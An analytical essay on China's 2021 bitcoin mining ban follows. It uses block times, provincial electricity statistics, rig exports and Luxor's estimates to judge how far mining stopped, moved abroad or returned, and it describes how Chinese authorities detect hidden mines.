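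So proxies don't explain most of July's zero, because the great majority of Chinese machines had stopped. By August the network was back to 121 EH/s, and the same subtraction puts China at 30 EH/s at most, about what Cambridge reported there a month later. The actual figure must have been lower, since some of the growth came from machines abroad. Still, the figures are consistent with a sequence that neither Cambridge nor CoinDesk describes, in which many miners switched off in June, restarted within weeks behind foreign proxies, and showed up as Chinese only in September.

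### Missing electricity

Electricity statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on what miners tell their pools. In a study that came out in August 2026, George and colleagues collected monthly consumption figures for China's 31 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023. Demand for power in China was changing for many reasons besides the ban. To separate out the ban's effect, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that a policy affected with the change over the same period in places that it didn't.

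Suppose monthly consumption rose by 2,000 gigawatt-hours in an average province without mines, but only by 830 in an average mining province. The method would attribute the missing 1,170 to the ban. This works only if consumption would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. To make that more plausible, George and colleagues adjusted for weather and for each province's seasonal pattern and long-term trend. They also found no sign that the groups were already diverging in the year before the ban.

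They estimate that electricity use fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month in each of the four main mining provinces, about 5% of what those provinces had been using. The total fall of 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month was 0.59% of China's electricity consumption by their calculation, or about as much as Portugal uses.

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect per province runs from a fall of nearly 2,500 gigawatt-hours to a rise of about 140, so the main result is not quite statistically significant. George and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the comparison provinces and months that best match the mining provinces before the ban. This produced a slightly smaller fall of 1,039 gigawatt-hours, which is statistically significant. When they let the ban's start date vary by province, the estimated falls were somewhat larger but no more certain.

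They tested two other explanations. One was that the mining provinces had stricter COVID-19 lockdowns after May 2021, so their factories might have used less power. An index of lockdown severity showed no meaningful difference between the groups, and neither did satellite measurements of night-time light, a rough guide to economic activity. Adjusting for lockdowns changed the estimate only from 1,170 to 1,127.

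The other was Beijing's energy targets, which gave provinces reasons to cut back on all heavy energy users. When George and colleagues adjusted for the NDRC's most serious warnings of June 2021, the estimated fall grew to 1,247. But this adjustment doesn't account for the targets' effect in Inner Mongolia, where 2,867 of the missing 4,679 gigawatt-hours occurred. Inner Mongolia wasn't among the nine provinces that received the warning, yet it had missed its 2020 target and was restricting steel, coke and ferroalloys in the same months as mining.

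### Could mining account for all of it?

At about 730 hours a month, 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month equals 6.4 gigawatts of equipment running continuously. In the spring of 2021, Cambridge estimated that bitcoin miners worldwide were using 129 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant 14.7 gigawatts. China's 44% share of that would be 6.5 gigawatts, which looks like a close match.

The match is partly luck. Cambridge Judge Business School has since revised its method. Its estimate for 2021 is now a little under 90 terawatt-hours, which would put the Chinese machines at roughly 4.5 gigawatts. Pilz and Heim's rough figure of 5 gigawatts lies in between. Miners of Ethereum and other currencies also used some power, but probably not enough to close the gap.

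A bigger problem is that the 6.4 gigawatts is an average over the 27 months from May 2021 to July 2023, not a measure of summer 2021. On Cambridge's figures, Chinese mining was back to 43% of its May level by September 2021 and 56% by January 2022. If it had stayed around there, the average saving should have been only 2 to 3 gigawatts. The wide margin of error easily covers that range, so the two sources don't strictly contradict each other, but the central estimate is two or three times what Cambridge's figures imply.

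Several things could have raised this estimate. Miners who switched to private hydropower may have disappeared from official statistics while continuing to mine. Some may have moved to provinces that George and colleagues used for comparison, which would raise consumption there and make the fall in the mining provinces look larger. Mining in China might also have kept growing without the ban, in which case the saving is larger than a comparison with May 2021 suggests. In Inner Mongolia, some of the drop in demand probably came from other industries.

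The results for individual provinces support the same conclusion. They show a fall of 3.9 gigawatts in Inner Mongolia, 2.4 in Yunnan and only 0.6 in Xinjiang. But Xinjiang and Sichuan were the largest mining provinces before the ban. Rauchs (2021) found that together they had 70% of Chinese hash rate at the start of the 2020 wet season, leaving 30% for Inner Mongolia, Yunnan and everywhere else. Even on Cambridge's older and higher estimate of power use, 30% of Chinese mining used less than 2 gigawatts, about half the fall shown for Inner Mongolia alone.

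Sichuan is also puzzling, because George and colleagues estimate that consumption there rose by 354 gigawatt-hours a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They suggest that the province enforced the ban leniently at first. They also suggest that miners turned to small hidden dams, but this doesn't explain much, because official consumption should have fallen if miners had left the grid, even with their machines still running.

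The study's electricity supply figures also cast doubt on the Sichuan result. After the ban, Sichuan generated about 1,540 gigawatt-hours a month more than expected, as two large dams opened in Sichuan and Yunnan in June 2021, but it sent about 3,370 more to other provinces. Unless Sichuan also bought in more power, its own users had less than expected. The statistics may count the new dams' output in one province and their exports in another, in which case these figures are weak evidence about Sichuan's miners.

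Supply figures for the four provinces together are easier to interpret. Their total generation barely changed, but on average each province sent 1,679 gigawatt-hours more per month to the rest of China, a rise of 14%. Each also generated an average of 953 gigawatt-hours less per month from coal and other fossil fuels, or 1,125 less after adjusting for the new dams. Some of the power that mines had used evidently went to customers elsewhere in China.

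The block times are the best evidence for the summer itself, and like the map, they indicate that Chinese mining had nearly stopped by early July. In August the map still showed no mining in China, but the network was growing fast enough that a large Chinese revival can't be ruled out. The electricity statistics confirm that the mining provinces lost several gigawatts of demand, but they don't show how much of that loss had happened by July or how much of it came from mining.

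## Where did the machines go?

By January 2022, seven months after Sichuan cut off its mines, the bitcoin network had more computing power than before the ban. Most of the growth was in the United States. The table gives hash rates from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The approximate figures are the shares quoted by fDi Intelligence multiplied by the network total.

| | June 2021 (EH/s) | August 2021 (EH/s) | January 2022 (EH/s) |
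|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.2 | 42.7 | 71.0 |
| Kazakhstan | about 11 | about 22 | 24.8 |
| Canada | about 7 | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| World | 120 | 121 | 188 |

Russia has plenty of energy and a long border with China, but its reported hash rate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August to 8.74 in January. Cambridge suggested that miners were wary of political risk, since Russia's central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

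Rigs that left China can explain roughly half of the growth in mining abroad. Between May 2021 and January 2022, mining outside China grew by about 58 EH/s, while reported mining in China fell by about 31 EH/s. New machines can explain much of the rest. One American company, Core Scientific, had 188,824 rigs on order, according to The Block's *Here's the new geography of the bitcoin mining industry* (2021). It had announced the purchase of 112,800 of them in April, before the ban.

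### Selling, shipping and waiting for power

Miners who lost their electricity could sell their rigs, ship them abroad or look for another power supply in China. They couldn't repurpose their bitcoin chips the way Ethereum miners later repurposed their GPUs.

So many miners tried to sell their machines that the market collapsed. By late June, the best rigs cost about 75% less than in April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CoinDesk. Bitmain stopped selling new machines for immediate delivery to avoid pushing prices down further. It also offered to help customers find electricity in ten countries, including Canada and Angola, according to The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders* (2021).

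The quickest moves abroad took days. BIT Mining, a Chinese company listed in New York, learned on 19 June that its Sichuan data centre would lose power at nine that evening. It expected its first 320 machines in Kazakhstan to be running by 27 June, Forkast reported. By late July it had 3,819 machines working there and another 4,033 waiting for installation, according to The Block. Together these were about a sixth of the roughly 50,000 it had been running in Xinjiang and Qinghai.

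Bit Digital, a New York company with most of its rigs in China, took much longer, even though it had started moving machines in late 2020. It sold about a third of its Chinese fleet in the second quarter of 2021 and shipped the rest to North America. Ostroff and Yu (2021), in *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’*, report that miners had to deal with rigs that break easily if shaken, freight that was expensive because of the pandemic, and a 25% US tariff on computers from China. At a warehouse in Shenzhen, workers cleaned, tested and repaired dirty, rusty machines before putting them on planes.

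The worst delays came after the machines arrived. The last of Bit Digital's rigs left China by the end of September and reached North America by 17 November. But in mid-March 2022, only about 39% of the company's fleet was running in the United States, according to Bit Digital (2022), and it hoped to finish deploying the fleet in the second half of the year. Compute North, which housed rigs for Bit Digital and others, told Ostroff and Yu that Chinese miners were asking for more space than it had. The Block reported that an executive at Foundry, an American mining firm, warned that most transformers and other electrical equipment from Chinese mines would not meet Western safety codes.

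Nobody knows exactly how many machines left. The Financial Times found that 14 large companies had moved more than 2 million out of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. Most of those must have been old, because 2 million of the newest rigs would have produced about 200 EH/s, more than the entire network. The Rio Times cites an estimate from BitRiver, a Moscow mining company, that Russia alone had received 1.8 million. Even 1.8 million Antminer S9s, an old model that makes about 14 trillion attempts a second, would have produced about 25 EH/s. That is nearly three times what Cambridge reported for all of Russia in January, so either most of the machines were idle or one of the figures is badly wrong.

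Some machines never came back into use. According to ForkLog, the mining company Bitfury estimated that the ban had switched off 90 EH/s of equipment drawing 5.2 gigawatts, and that 22 EH/s of it was too outdated to return. The outdated machines made up about a quarter of the lost hash rate but drew 2.6 gigawatts, half of the power. This helps explain why the global hash rate recovered fully while mining's electricity use did not.

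### How much of the ban's effect did relocation undo?

George and colleagues estimate that growth in American mining undid 31% of the ban's effect on electricity use and 37% of its effect on fossil-fuel generation. Economists call this leakage, the part of a rule's effect that is lost because the activity moves elsewhere or the equipment is put to another use.

George and colleagues first looked at trade data. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to six major mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of similar electronics. Exports to the United States grew by $33.8 million a month. American imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to similar products, and went mainly to states that already had large mines. The increase peaked several months after the ban. The researchers take this timing as a sign that American miners were expanding, and that Chinese owners selling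 off idle machines can't account for all of the increase.

The customs figures are only a rough guide, because the codes cover more than mining equipment. Before the ban, the five main American mining states each imported an average of $243.5 million a month under the code that covers hashboards, the circuit boards inside a mining rig. Much of that must have been ordinary computer parts.

The researchers then used the same method on American states as they had on Chinese provinces. Relative to other states, monthly electricity consumption in Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California rose by an average of 416 gigawatt-hours per state. The total increase of 2,078 gigawatt-hours a month is equivalent to 2.8 gigawatts running continuously. Businesses accounted for the increase, while households used no more than before.

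Much of the extra power came from old coal plants. After the ban, the monthly output of old coal plants in the mining states grew by about 42 gigawatt-hours relative to that of old coal plants elsewhere, and they ran 1.8 hours a day longer than they otherwise would have. Most of that relative gain reflects falling output in other states, where utilities were winding such plants down. Gas plants and newer coal plants showed no increase.

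To get the 31%, George and colleagues analysed both countries in a single regression. It gave a rise of 419 gigawatt-hours a month in each of the five American states and, as they read it, a fall of 1,692 in each of the four Chinese provinces:

(419 × 5) / (1,692 × 4) = 2,095 / 6,768 = 31%

The same calculation for fossil-fuel generation, with a rise of 426 and a fall of 1,421, gives 37%.

This calculation contains a mistake. In the paper's equation, 1,692 is the gap between the change in Chinese mining provinces and the change in American mining states, so it already includes the American rise of 419. Subtracting that rise gives a fall of 1,273 in each Chinese province, which is close to the paper's estimate of 1,170 for China alone. With that correction, leakage is 41% for electricity and 54% for fossil-fuel generation. The paper's separate estimates for the two countries give almost the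 same results, 44% and 54%.

California accounts for more than a third of the American increase, but George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there and suspect that proxy servers inflate its hash rate. When they treat it as a non-mining state, the increase in the other four states is about 1,250 gigawatt-hours a month, or 27% of the fall in China.

Other errors also bias the estimate in both directions. The method attributes any unusual growth in those states' power use to the ban, even growth from mines that companies had already planned. But it leaves out every other country that received Chinese rigs, and it overstates the Chinese saving by including cuts by other industries in Inner Mongolia. Between a quarter and a half is a fair estimate for the United States alone.

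The ban probably still reduced world emissions in its first two years. George and colleagues put the saving in China at nearly 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a month, and on the corrected figures, extra emissions from American plants offset about half of it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, however, cites research by de Vries and others (2022) that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint. Miners lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, so the power they used may well have become dirtier on average. But the dams kept running, and other customers used the electricity. Total emissions depend on how much fossil fuel is burned in power plants, and that fell more in China than it rose in the United States.

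### Kazakhstan's boom and crackdown

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with Xinjiang, and its hash rate more than doubled between June and October 2021, to a peak of 27.31 EH/s. The country's grid couldn't supply enough power. Electricity demand normally grew by about 2% a year, but in 2021 it was up by about 7%, or some 1,500 megawatts, and the energy ministry blamed miners. In September the energy minister proposed limiting new supplies to 1 megawatt per mine and 100 megawatts for the whole industry, according to Kumenov. On 15 October, after three big coal plants shut down, the national grid operator began rationing power.

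The government dropped the minister's limits after miners objected, but changed the law so that the grid operator could cut them off during shortages. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Xive, a company that housed rigs for other miners, was without power about half the time, then 80% of the time, and finally all the time. In January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown during deadly unrest stopped many mines. A local miner told Forkast that later that month the authorities cut power to all miners until January 31.

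Kazakhstan's officials gave conflicting estimates of how much mining the country had. In November 2021 the government estimated that illegal mines might be using twice as much power as registered ones, according to Fortune (2021). The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* reports that the following January the energy minister put registered mines at over 600 megawatts and unregistered ones at only 340. Khodjayev (2023), in *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city*, cites local estimates of more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, two-thirds of it illicit. The higher total looks more plausible for the peak, because 27 EH/s would have needed about 1.6 gigawatts if Kazakhstan's rigs were as efficient as the ones Bitfury counted in China.

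President Tokayev complained that Kazakhstan was getting practically no financial return from mining. From January 2022, registered miners paid a tax of one tenge per kilowatt-hour, and by February legislators wanted to raise it tenfold, according to *It's a mess* (2022). The original rate was only about $2 per megawatt-hour, far below even the minimum surcharge in China. Power cuts did more than the tax to drive miners out. Forkast reported that BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan the year before, had decided to move its operations again, to North America. By the end of 2022, the coal town of Ekibastuz had many empty cryptocurrency mines.

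Kazakhstan never regained its place. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates its hash rate at about 15 EH/s in June 2026, down from 21 a year earlier. The 2026 estimate is a little over half of Cambridge's figure for the 2021 peak, although the worldwide network had grown about fivefold since January 2022.

Kazakhstan's government now wants miners back, on its own terms. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, large miners can share a 300-megawatt supply at regulated prices if they give part of their coins to a state reserve, according to *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Nakispekova, 2026). To qualify, a company must own a data centre of at least 150 megawatts at a single address. The government is also letting miners generate their own electricity from surplus oil-field gas, according to *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated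 by excess oil field* (Euronews, 2026).

### What would have kept the world total down?

China and Kazakhstan both drove miners out within a year, yet the Bitcoin network's hash rate still reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. Each time miners in one country switched off, the others earned more and had reason to add machines. A government can remove mining from its own territory, but the world total will recover as long as the rigs survive and someone with cheap electricity will take them.

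Confiscating the machines would have slowed the recovery but probably not prevented it. The network lost about 50 EH/s in the two weeks after the Xinjiang and Sichuan orders, and 500,000 of the newest machines could replace that capacity. Two American companies, Core Scientific and Marathon, together had nearly 290,000 of these on order.

Beijing would have had to restrict new machines as well. It was well placed to do so, because companies founded in China made nearly all the world's mining rigs. An export ban, combined with confiscation, would have held back miners everywhere, at least until foreign firms learned to make competitive chips or the manufacturers moved abroad. Alternatively, other governments could have refused to let the machines in or to supply them with power. The United States would have had to join them, since Kazakhstan's crackdown sent some rigs on to North America.

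A fall in bitcoin's price can also shrink the network, though not necessarily for long. The price fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, and the hash rate dropped 12% from its December peak. Philpot attributes the decline mainly to owners switching off older machines that no longer covered their costs. Owners could restart many of these machines when mining paid better, and by late October 2026 the network was back to nearly 1,100 EH/s.

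## How much mining is there in China now?

In June 2026, five years after the ban, China had about 115 EH/s of bitcoin mining, or 12.2% of the world total, according to an estimate by Luxor, an American company that sells services to miners and publishes the Hashrate Index website. Philpot uses that estimate to rank China third, behind the United States and Russia. This is more computing power than the 71 EH/s China had in May 2021, but it earns a much smaller share of the coins and probably uses about half as much electricity. The evidence supports the conclusion that mining in China is large, has lasted, and is far below its share before the ban, but it is too weak to establish whether the true figure is 80 EH/s or 150, or which provinces the machines are in.

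### Estimates since January 2022

The Cambridge mining map ends in January 2022, when it showed China with 21.11% of the network. That figure was based on data from three pools with 33% of the world's hash rate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Cambridge Judge Business School now calls the map outdated. Its 2024 survey of mining firms was available in Chinese and English but collected no hash rate data from China. The survey could only cite conflicting reports on how much mining remained there.

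Luxor launched its own map on 26 February 2025, according to Luxor's *Changelog*, and updates it every quarter. The earliest figures, for December 2024, appear in *2024 Year in Review* (Farahani, Harper and colleagues, 2025). Neither map covers the nearly three years between the earlier map's last figures and Luxor's first.

| Period | China (EH/s) | China's share | Network (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
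| January 2022 | 40 | 21.1% | 188 | Cambridge |
| December 2024 | 110 | 13.8% | 800 | Luxor |
| Third quarter 2025 | 125 | 13.8% | about 905 | Luxor |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 145 | 14.1% | about 1,030 | Luxor |
| First quarter 2026 | 125 | 11.7% | 1,066 | Luxor |
| Second quarter 2026 | 120 | 12.0% | 1,004 | Luxor |
| Third quarter 2026 | 115 | 12.2% | 940 | Luxor |

Between the first two rows, China's hash rate nearly tripled, but its share fell by a third because the network's total hash rate more than quadrupled. Some of the difference may come from a change of method. Philpot attributes the drop at the start of 2026 to a round of closures in Xinjiang. Since then, China's hash rate has fallen slightly further, but its share has risen slightly because miners elsewhere switched off faster.

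CryptoQuant, a cryptocurrency data firm, estimated China's share at 15 to 20% in November 2025. That would be 155 to 205 EH/s on a network of about 1,030 EH/s, higher than Luxor's figure of 145 EH/s.

Luxor's figures look more precise than they are. For December 2024 it gave China 13.75% of the network and Russia 15.625%, which are 110 and 125 divided by 800. Its hashrate estimates for China are all multiples of five, so the falls from 125 to 120 and then to 115 are each a single rounding step. The reports also contain errors. In the second quarter of 2026, Philpot listed China among the countries losing market share, down 1.35%, although Luxor's numbers show its share rising from 11.7% to 12.0%.

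### How Luxor makes its estimates

Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a "weighted blend" of mining pool data, machine sales and the use of firmware, the software that controls a rig. Farahani and colleagues add that Luxor also uses its "best estimates". Neither source gives the weights or shows how much of the Chinese figure is judgement, and the quarterly updates give no margin of error.

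Farahani and colleagues present the blend as an improvement on maps like Cambridge's. They object that pools record the internet address from which a customer opens the account dashboard, and a mine's owner may do that from another country. But Cambridge describes its data as the addresses of mining facility operators connecting to the pools' servers. If that description is right, the objection doesn't apply to Cambridge's map. Proxies are still a problem for the map, and they affect Luxor's pool data too.

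Luxor's own pool is also small. Hashrate Index once showed it with 28.4 EH/s, or 2.76% of the network. Even if every machine in the pool had been in China, Luxor would have seen only about a quarter of the 115 EH/s it attributes to the country. Probably only a few were, since a miner hiding from the Chinese authorities has little reason to choose an American pool.

Luxor also trades mining machines, so it knows where many of them go. But it can't tell from a delivery address whether a rig is running, whether the buyer has resold it, or how many older rigs its owner has switched off. Luxor could miss a lot of Chinese mining, because rigs that go straight from a Chinese factory to a Chinese mine may never pass through an American broker. It could also overcount if dealers in China buy machines and send them on to Russia or Central Asia.

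Luxor's firmware may be its least useful source of information about mining in China. A company can learn a good deal about a rig that runs its software, but Luxor's firmware ran only 3.3% of the hash rate in the Cambridge survey, compared with 44.4% for the manufacturers' own software and 26.4% for a rival called Vnish. These figures come from 31 firms, none of which reported mining in China, so they don't show how many Chinese miners use Luxor's product.

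Combining three sources helps when their errors differ, but these three could easily err in the same direction because they all rely on an American company's view of a trade that Chinese miners have every reason to hide. Luxor's estimates can also jump when it gets better information about a country. After its figure for Pakistan rose from 0.3 to 4 EH/s in one quarter, Philpot acknowledged that some of the mines might have existed earlier without Luxor measuring them.

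Luxor makes its money by selling miners pool membership, firmware, rigs, energy services and contracts for hedging against changes in mining income. Philpot, who writes the quarterly updates, is its marketing director. The company has a commercial reason to publish a number for every country each quarter, even where it has very little information, but it is hard to see what it would gain by exaggerating the amount of mining in China in particular. People who buy and sell rigs for a living also hear things that academics don't, and no one else publishes a series like this.

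### Can anyone check the figures?

In 2021 anyone could confirm a Chinese shutdown by timing bitcoin's blocks, because China had 44% of the network. This method no longer works well. The network's average hashrate had only just climbed back above 1,000 EH/s in the week to 22 October 2026 (NewsBTC, *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds*, 2026). Then on 14 November bitcoin's software cut mining difficulty by 9.13%, to 134.82 trillion (NewsBTC, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room*, 2026).

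Difficulty converts directly into hash rate. At difficulty D, a block takes about D × 2³² attempts on average, and the software aims for one block every 600 seconds:

134.82 trillion × 2³² / 600 ≈ 965 EH/s

The same calculation for the difficulty before the cut gives about 1,062 EH/s. So the network lost nearly 100 EH/s within weeks, almost as much as Luxor estimates China has. If every mine in China had closed in that fortnight, the effect on block times would have been much the same.

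Company accounts don't settle the question either. TheEnergyMag (2025) counted 27 companies, most of them listed on stock exchanges, that together mined over 34% of all new bitcoin in December 2024. That was twice the share it could attribute to known companies three years earlier. The rest of the network, about two-thirds, is still large enough to include 110 EH/s in China, or twice that.

The Cambridge survey allows a better test of Luxor's estimates, though for the United States rather than China. The firms that answered had 48% of the network in June 2024, and 75.4% of their mining was in the United States, which comes to 36% of the whole network. Luxor's figure for all American mining six months later was also 36%, which would mean that every American miner answered the survey, and some surely didn't. Either the American share fell in the second half of 2024, or the survey counts some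 rigs twice (once for the owner and once for the company housing them), or Luxor's American figure is too low. If it is too low, Luxor's figures for other countries are too high on average. If the United States really had 45%, for example, and the other countries' shares were reduced in proportion, China's would fall from 13.75% to 11.8%, or from 110 EH/s to about 95.

The survey also rules out a return to near China's old share by mid-2024. Firms that reported no mining in China had 48% of the network, so a Chinese share of 44% would have left only 8% for all other miners. Luxor estimates Russia's share alone at around 16%, and the surveyed firms had hardly any of their machines there.

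Revenue data from Canaan, one of the three main rig makers, suggests that mining in China has grown. China accounted for 2.8% of Canaan's revenue in 2022, 30.3% in 2024, and reportedly more than half in the second quarter of 2025. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on internet addresses or on Luxor, whose estimates of mining in China also rose, from 110 to 145 EH/s during 2025.

Falling sales elsewhere can't explain much of the rise in China's share of Canaan's revenue up to 2024. If Canaan's Chinese sales had stayed flat, its total revenue would have had to shrink by more than nine-tenths for China's share to reach 30.3%, and it did not shrink that much. Quarterly shares are less reliable, since one big customer can change them. In the autumn of 2025 Canaan announced a record order of 50,000 rigs from the United States (TheEnergyMag, *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China*,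 2025), which may well have lowered China's share again soon afterwards.

Canaan is also too small for its sales to show how much mining there is in China. Its machines provided only 2.1% of the hash rate in the Cambridge survey. Luxor thinks China added 35 EH/s between December 2024 and the autumn of 2025. That would take 175,000 rigs making 200 trillion attempts a second each, three and a half times as many as in Canaan's record order. If Luxor is right, most of the growth must have come from other makers' machines or from old rigs that miners switched back on.

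### More computing on less electricity

Whether Chinese mining has shrunk or grown since the ban depends on the measure used. The table compares Cambridge's figures for May 2021 with Luxor's for June 2026.

| | May 2021 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World hash rate | 161 EH/s | 940 EH/s |
| China's hash rate | 71 EH/s | 115 EH/s |
| China's share | 44% | 12.2% |
| New bitcoins earned in China | about 396 a day | about 55 a day |
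| Electricity used in China | 4 to 4.5 GW | probably 2 to 3 GW |

China's hash rate rose by about 60%, while the rest of the world's rose more than ninefold, from 90 to 825 EH/s. If China had kept 44% of the network, it would now have over 400 EH/s. But its share had been falling since 2019 and might well have kept falling without a ban, so that figure doesn't measure how much mining the ban prevented.

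Income has fallen more steeply than China's share of mining because bitcoin's software has halved the reward since 2021. At the April 2021 price, 396 coins were worth about $25.7 million. In mid-2026, with bitcoin in the low $60,000s, 55 coins were worth about $3.4 million. Miners in China now use more computing power than they did before the ban but take in about an eighth as much money.

Two estimates put the power used by mining in China in 2021 at about 4.1 and 4.5 gigawatts. The lower one starts from Bitfury's estimate that the ban switched off 90 EH/s drawing 5.2 gigawatts, or 58 joules per trillion attempts, and applies that rate to China's 71 EH/s. The higher one is derived from Cambridge's revised estimate for the whole network.

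Nobody has published the efficiency of the rigs running in China today, so an estimate has to borrow figures from elsewhere:

| Assumed machines | Joules per trillion attempts | Power for 115 EH/s |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models, according to Luxor | 14 to 17 | 1.6 to 2.0 GW |
| World average in December 2025, from Cambridge's preliminary figures | about 20 | 2.3 GW |
| Firms in the 2024 Cambridge survey | 28 | 3.2 GW |
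| Old rigs on very cheap power | 40 | 4.6 GW |

The world average is the natural starting point for estimating the efficiency of Chinese rigs, but they may be older than most. In mid-2026, miners were earning a little over $30 a day for each thousand trillion attempts per second. At $32, a rig that uses 25 joules per trillion attempts brings in about $53 for every megawatt-hour, and one that uses 40 joules brings in about $33. The 40-joule rig would lose money at most American mines, but someone with a private line to a remote Chinese power station might still run it at a profit.

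Luxor's account of the Xinjiang closures also suggests that the machines were old. Philpot writes that about 400,000 rigs shut down, and Luxor cut its estimate for China by 20 EH/s. That is 50 trillion attempts a second per rig, about half the output of the Antminer S19, which Cambridge used as its typical example of a machine that miners were retiring in 2024. The number of rigs may be wrong, or other miners may have added machines in the same months. But if this figure is even roughly right, 2.3 gigawatts is too low for China as a whole, and 3 would be a better guess. The total would match 2021 only if nearly the entire industry were running on hardware that most of the world has discarded, and Canaan's sales show that Chinese miners have also been buying new rigs.

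These figures cover only machines that are switched on. In the spring of 2026, Philpot estimated that 252 EH/s of older capacity was idle worldwide because mining paid badly. If China's share of this idle capacity matched its share of the running network, the country had another 30 EH/s that could be switched on if mining paid better.

Mining machines became almost three times as efficient in five years, so a country could have halved the electricity its miners used and still ended up with about 40% more computing power than it started with. Something close to this seems to have happened in China. A regulator who measured a limit on computing in gigawatts would have counted that as a success, despite the increase in computing power.

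### Where in China?

Before the ban, some pools gave Cambridge a breakdown by province. Luxor's public data has none for China, and accounts of the mines' locations differ. Farahani's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2025* names Sichuan and its rainy-season hydropower, and Hashrate Index named Sichuan again a year later. But throughout 2025, suppliers told TheEnergyMag that brokers were shipping large batches of rigs to Xinjiang. The newsletter could not verify this, or rumours on social media that the authorities had raided mines there and seized hundreds of thousands of machines.

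If much of the industry ran on Sichuan's hydropower, China's hash rate should rise in the summer and fall in the winter, as Sichuan's own share did in 2020. Luxor's estimate rose from 125 EH/s in mid-2025 to 145 EH/s in the autumn, then fell back to 125 by January. Luxor attributes the fall to Xinjiang, but some of it could have been miners in Sichuan shutting down for the dry months. In that case the hash rate should have recovered the following summer, but the estimate for June 2026 was lower than it had been in the spring. However, June is early in the wet season, and bitcoin's price had fallen so far that the drop could have offset a modest seasonal gain. Luxor's estimates are rounded to the nearest 5 EH/s, which is too coarse to rule out either explanation.

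Electricity statistics could help show how much mining there is if the mines are close together. At 2.3 gigawatts, Chinese mining uses about 1,700 gigawatt-hours a month. George and colleagues' figures imply that an average mining province used around 23,000 a month at the time of the ban, so if all the machines were in one such province, they would add about 7% to its consumption. Spread across the whole country, they would add about 0.2%, far too little to distinguish from the effects of weather, even if they all ran on grid power.

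## How do the authorities find hidden mines?

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a hidden mine, but state-owned grid companies meter individual customers, and state-owned telecoms companies know which of their customers connect to mining pools. According to *Science and Technology Daily* (2022), a state newspaper, power companies watch for abnormal consumption, telecoms companies check for mining traffic, banks monitor suspicious payments and market regulators go through company registrations. In 2021 officials found large mines on the grid, small dams that sold power to miners, and thousands of addresses with a computer or two behind each. But they missed or left alone enough mining that China still had a fifth of the bitcoin network in January 2022. They seem to have lacked inspectors and willing local helpers more than data.

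### Electricity records

A bitcoin mine draws about as much power at three in the morning as at noon. Homes, shops and most workshops have quiet hours, so a heavy load that never varies is suspicious. Chinese meters take readings often enough to reveal one. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), engineers at a State Grid branch in Fujian, used readings taken every 15 minutes to look for misuse of the electricity supplied to car chargers. Their software grouped chargers by the shape of their daily load, compared each with a normal curve and flagged the unusual ones. The engineers weren't looking for mines, but a mine should be easier to spot because its load curve is nearly flat. Chinese miners have hidden in charging stations, among other places, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site.

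Cold stores, pumping stations and ordinary data centres also run day and night, though, and a meter doesn't show what a customer's machines are doing, so someone has to inspect the site. *Stealing Behavior Recognition Method Based on Electricity Characteristics Analysis* (2018), a study of electricity theft in Shandong, reports that the province had too few inspectors for its many widely scattered customers. The study's software could only list suspects, and staff then had to check them and feed the results back to improve the model.

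Even a good model can produce a long list of suspects. Suppose a province has a million business customers and 100 of them have mines. If the model catches 90 of the mines and wrongly flags just 1% of the other customers, inspectors have about 10,000 visits to make, or about 112 for every mine they find. They could shorten the list by checking only customers that draw more than a megawatt, but they would miss the small mines.

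After finding the 26 suspected mines in Sichuan, State Grid reminded its provincial branches later that summer to keep looking for mines, and its companies in Anhui, Gansu and Henan began inspections, according to Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners*.

The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) reports that some miners adapted by running their machines for only part of the week, while others made deals with factories that already used a lot of electricity. A one-megawatt mine at a factory drawing 20 megawatts adds only 5% to its consumption, an increase that a busy month could also cause. But the miner then relies on everyone at the factory to keep the mine secret.

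Grid records don't reveal a mine that takes its power directly from a small dam, so Yunnan's energy bureau checked the suppliers. Forkast reported that by the end of September 2021 the bureau had identified 246 small and medium-sized hydropower stations and told them to stop supplying bitcoin miners. In December the bureau announced that this illegal supply had fallen to zero. Checking dams takes more work than searching meter data, but the number of dams is limited, and their owners can't hide or move them.

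### Network traffic

A mine has to exchange data with a pool, wherever its electricity comes from. Pools advertise their servers so that members can connect, so investigators can look for internet customers who contact those servers. *Mining Trojan Monitoring of CERNET*, by the security research group NISL, describes a system that does this on China's education network. The system checks summary records of network connections against a list of pool addresses that NISL updates daily, and it breaks down the mining traffic by university. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), most of them at a state telecoms research institute, also identified mining from the distinctive messages that miners and pools exchange.

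A telecoms company can then match an address to a customer. In October 2021 miners shared a photograph of what appeared to be an official list for Shanghai. The list paired the addresses of China Telecom customers with the pools they had contacted and the coins they were thought to be mining, mostly Ethereum. In chat groups seen by The Block, small miners said their internet providers had phoned to question them and then sent staff to inspect.

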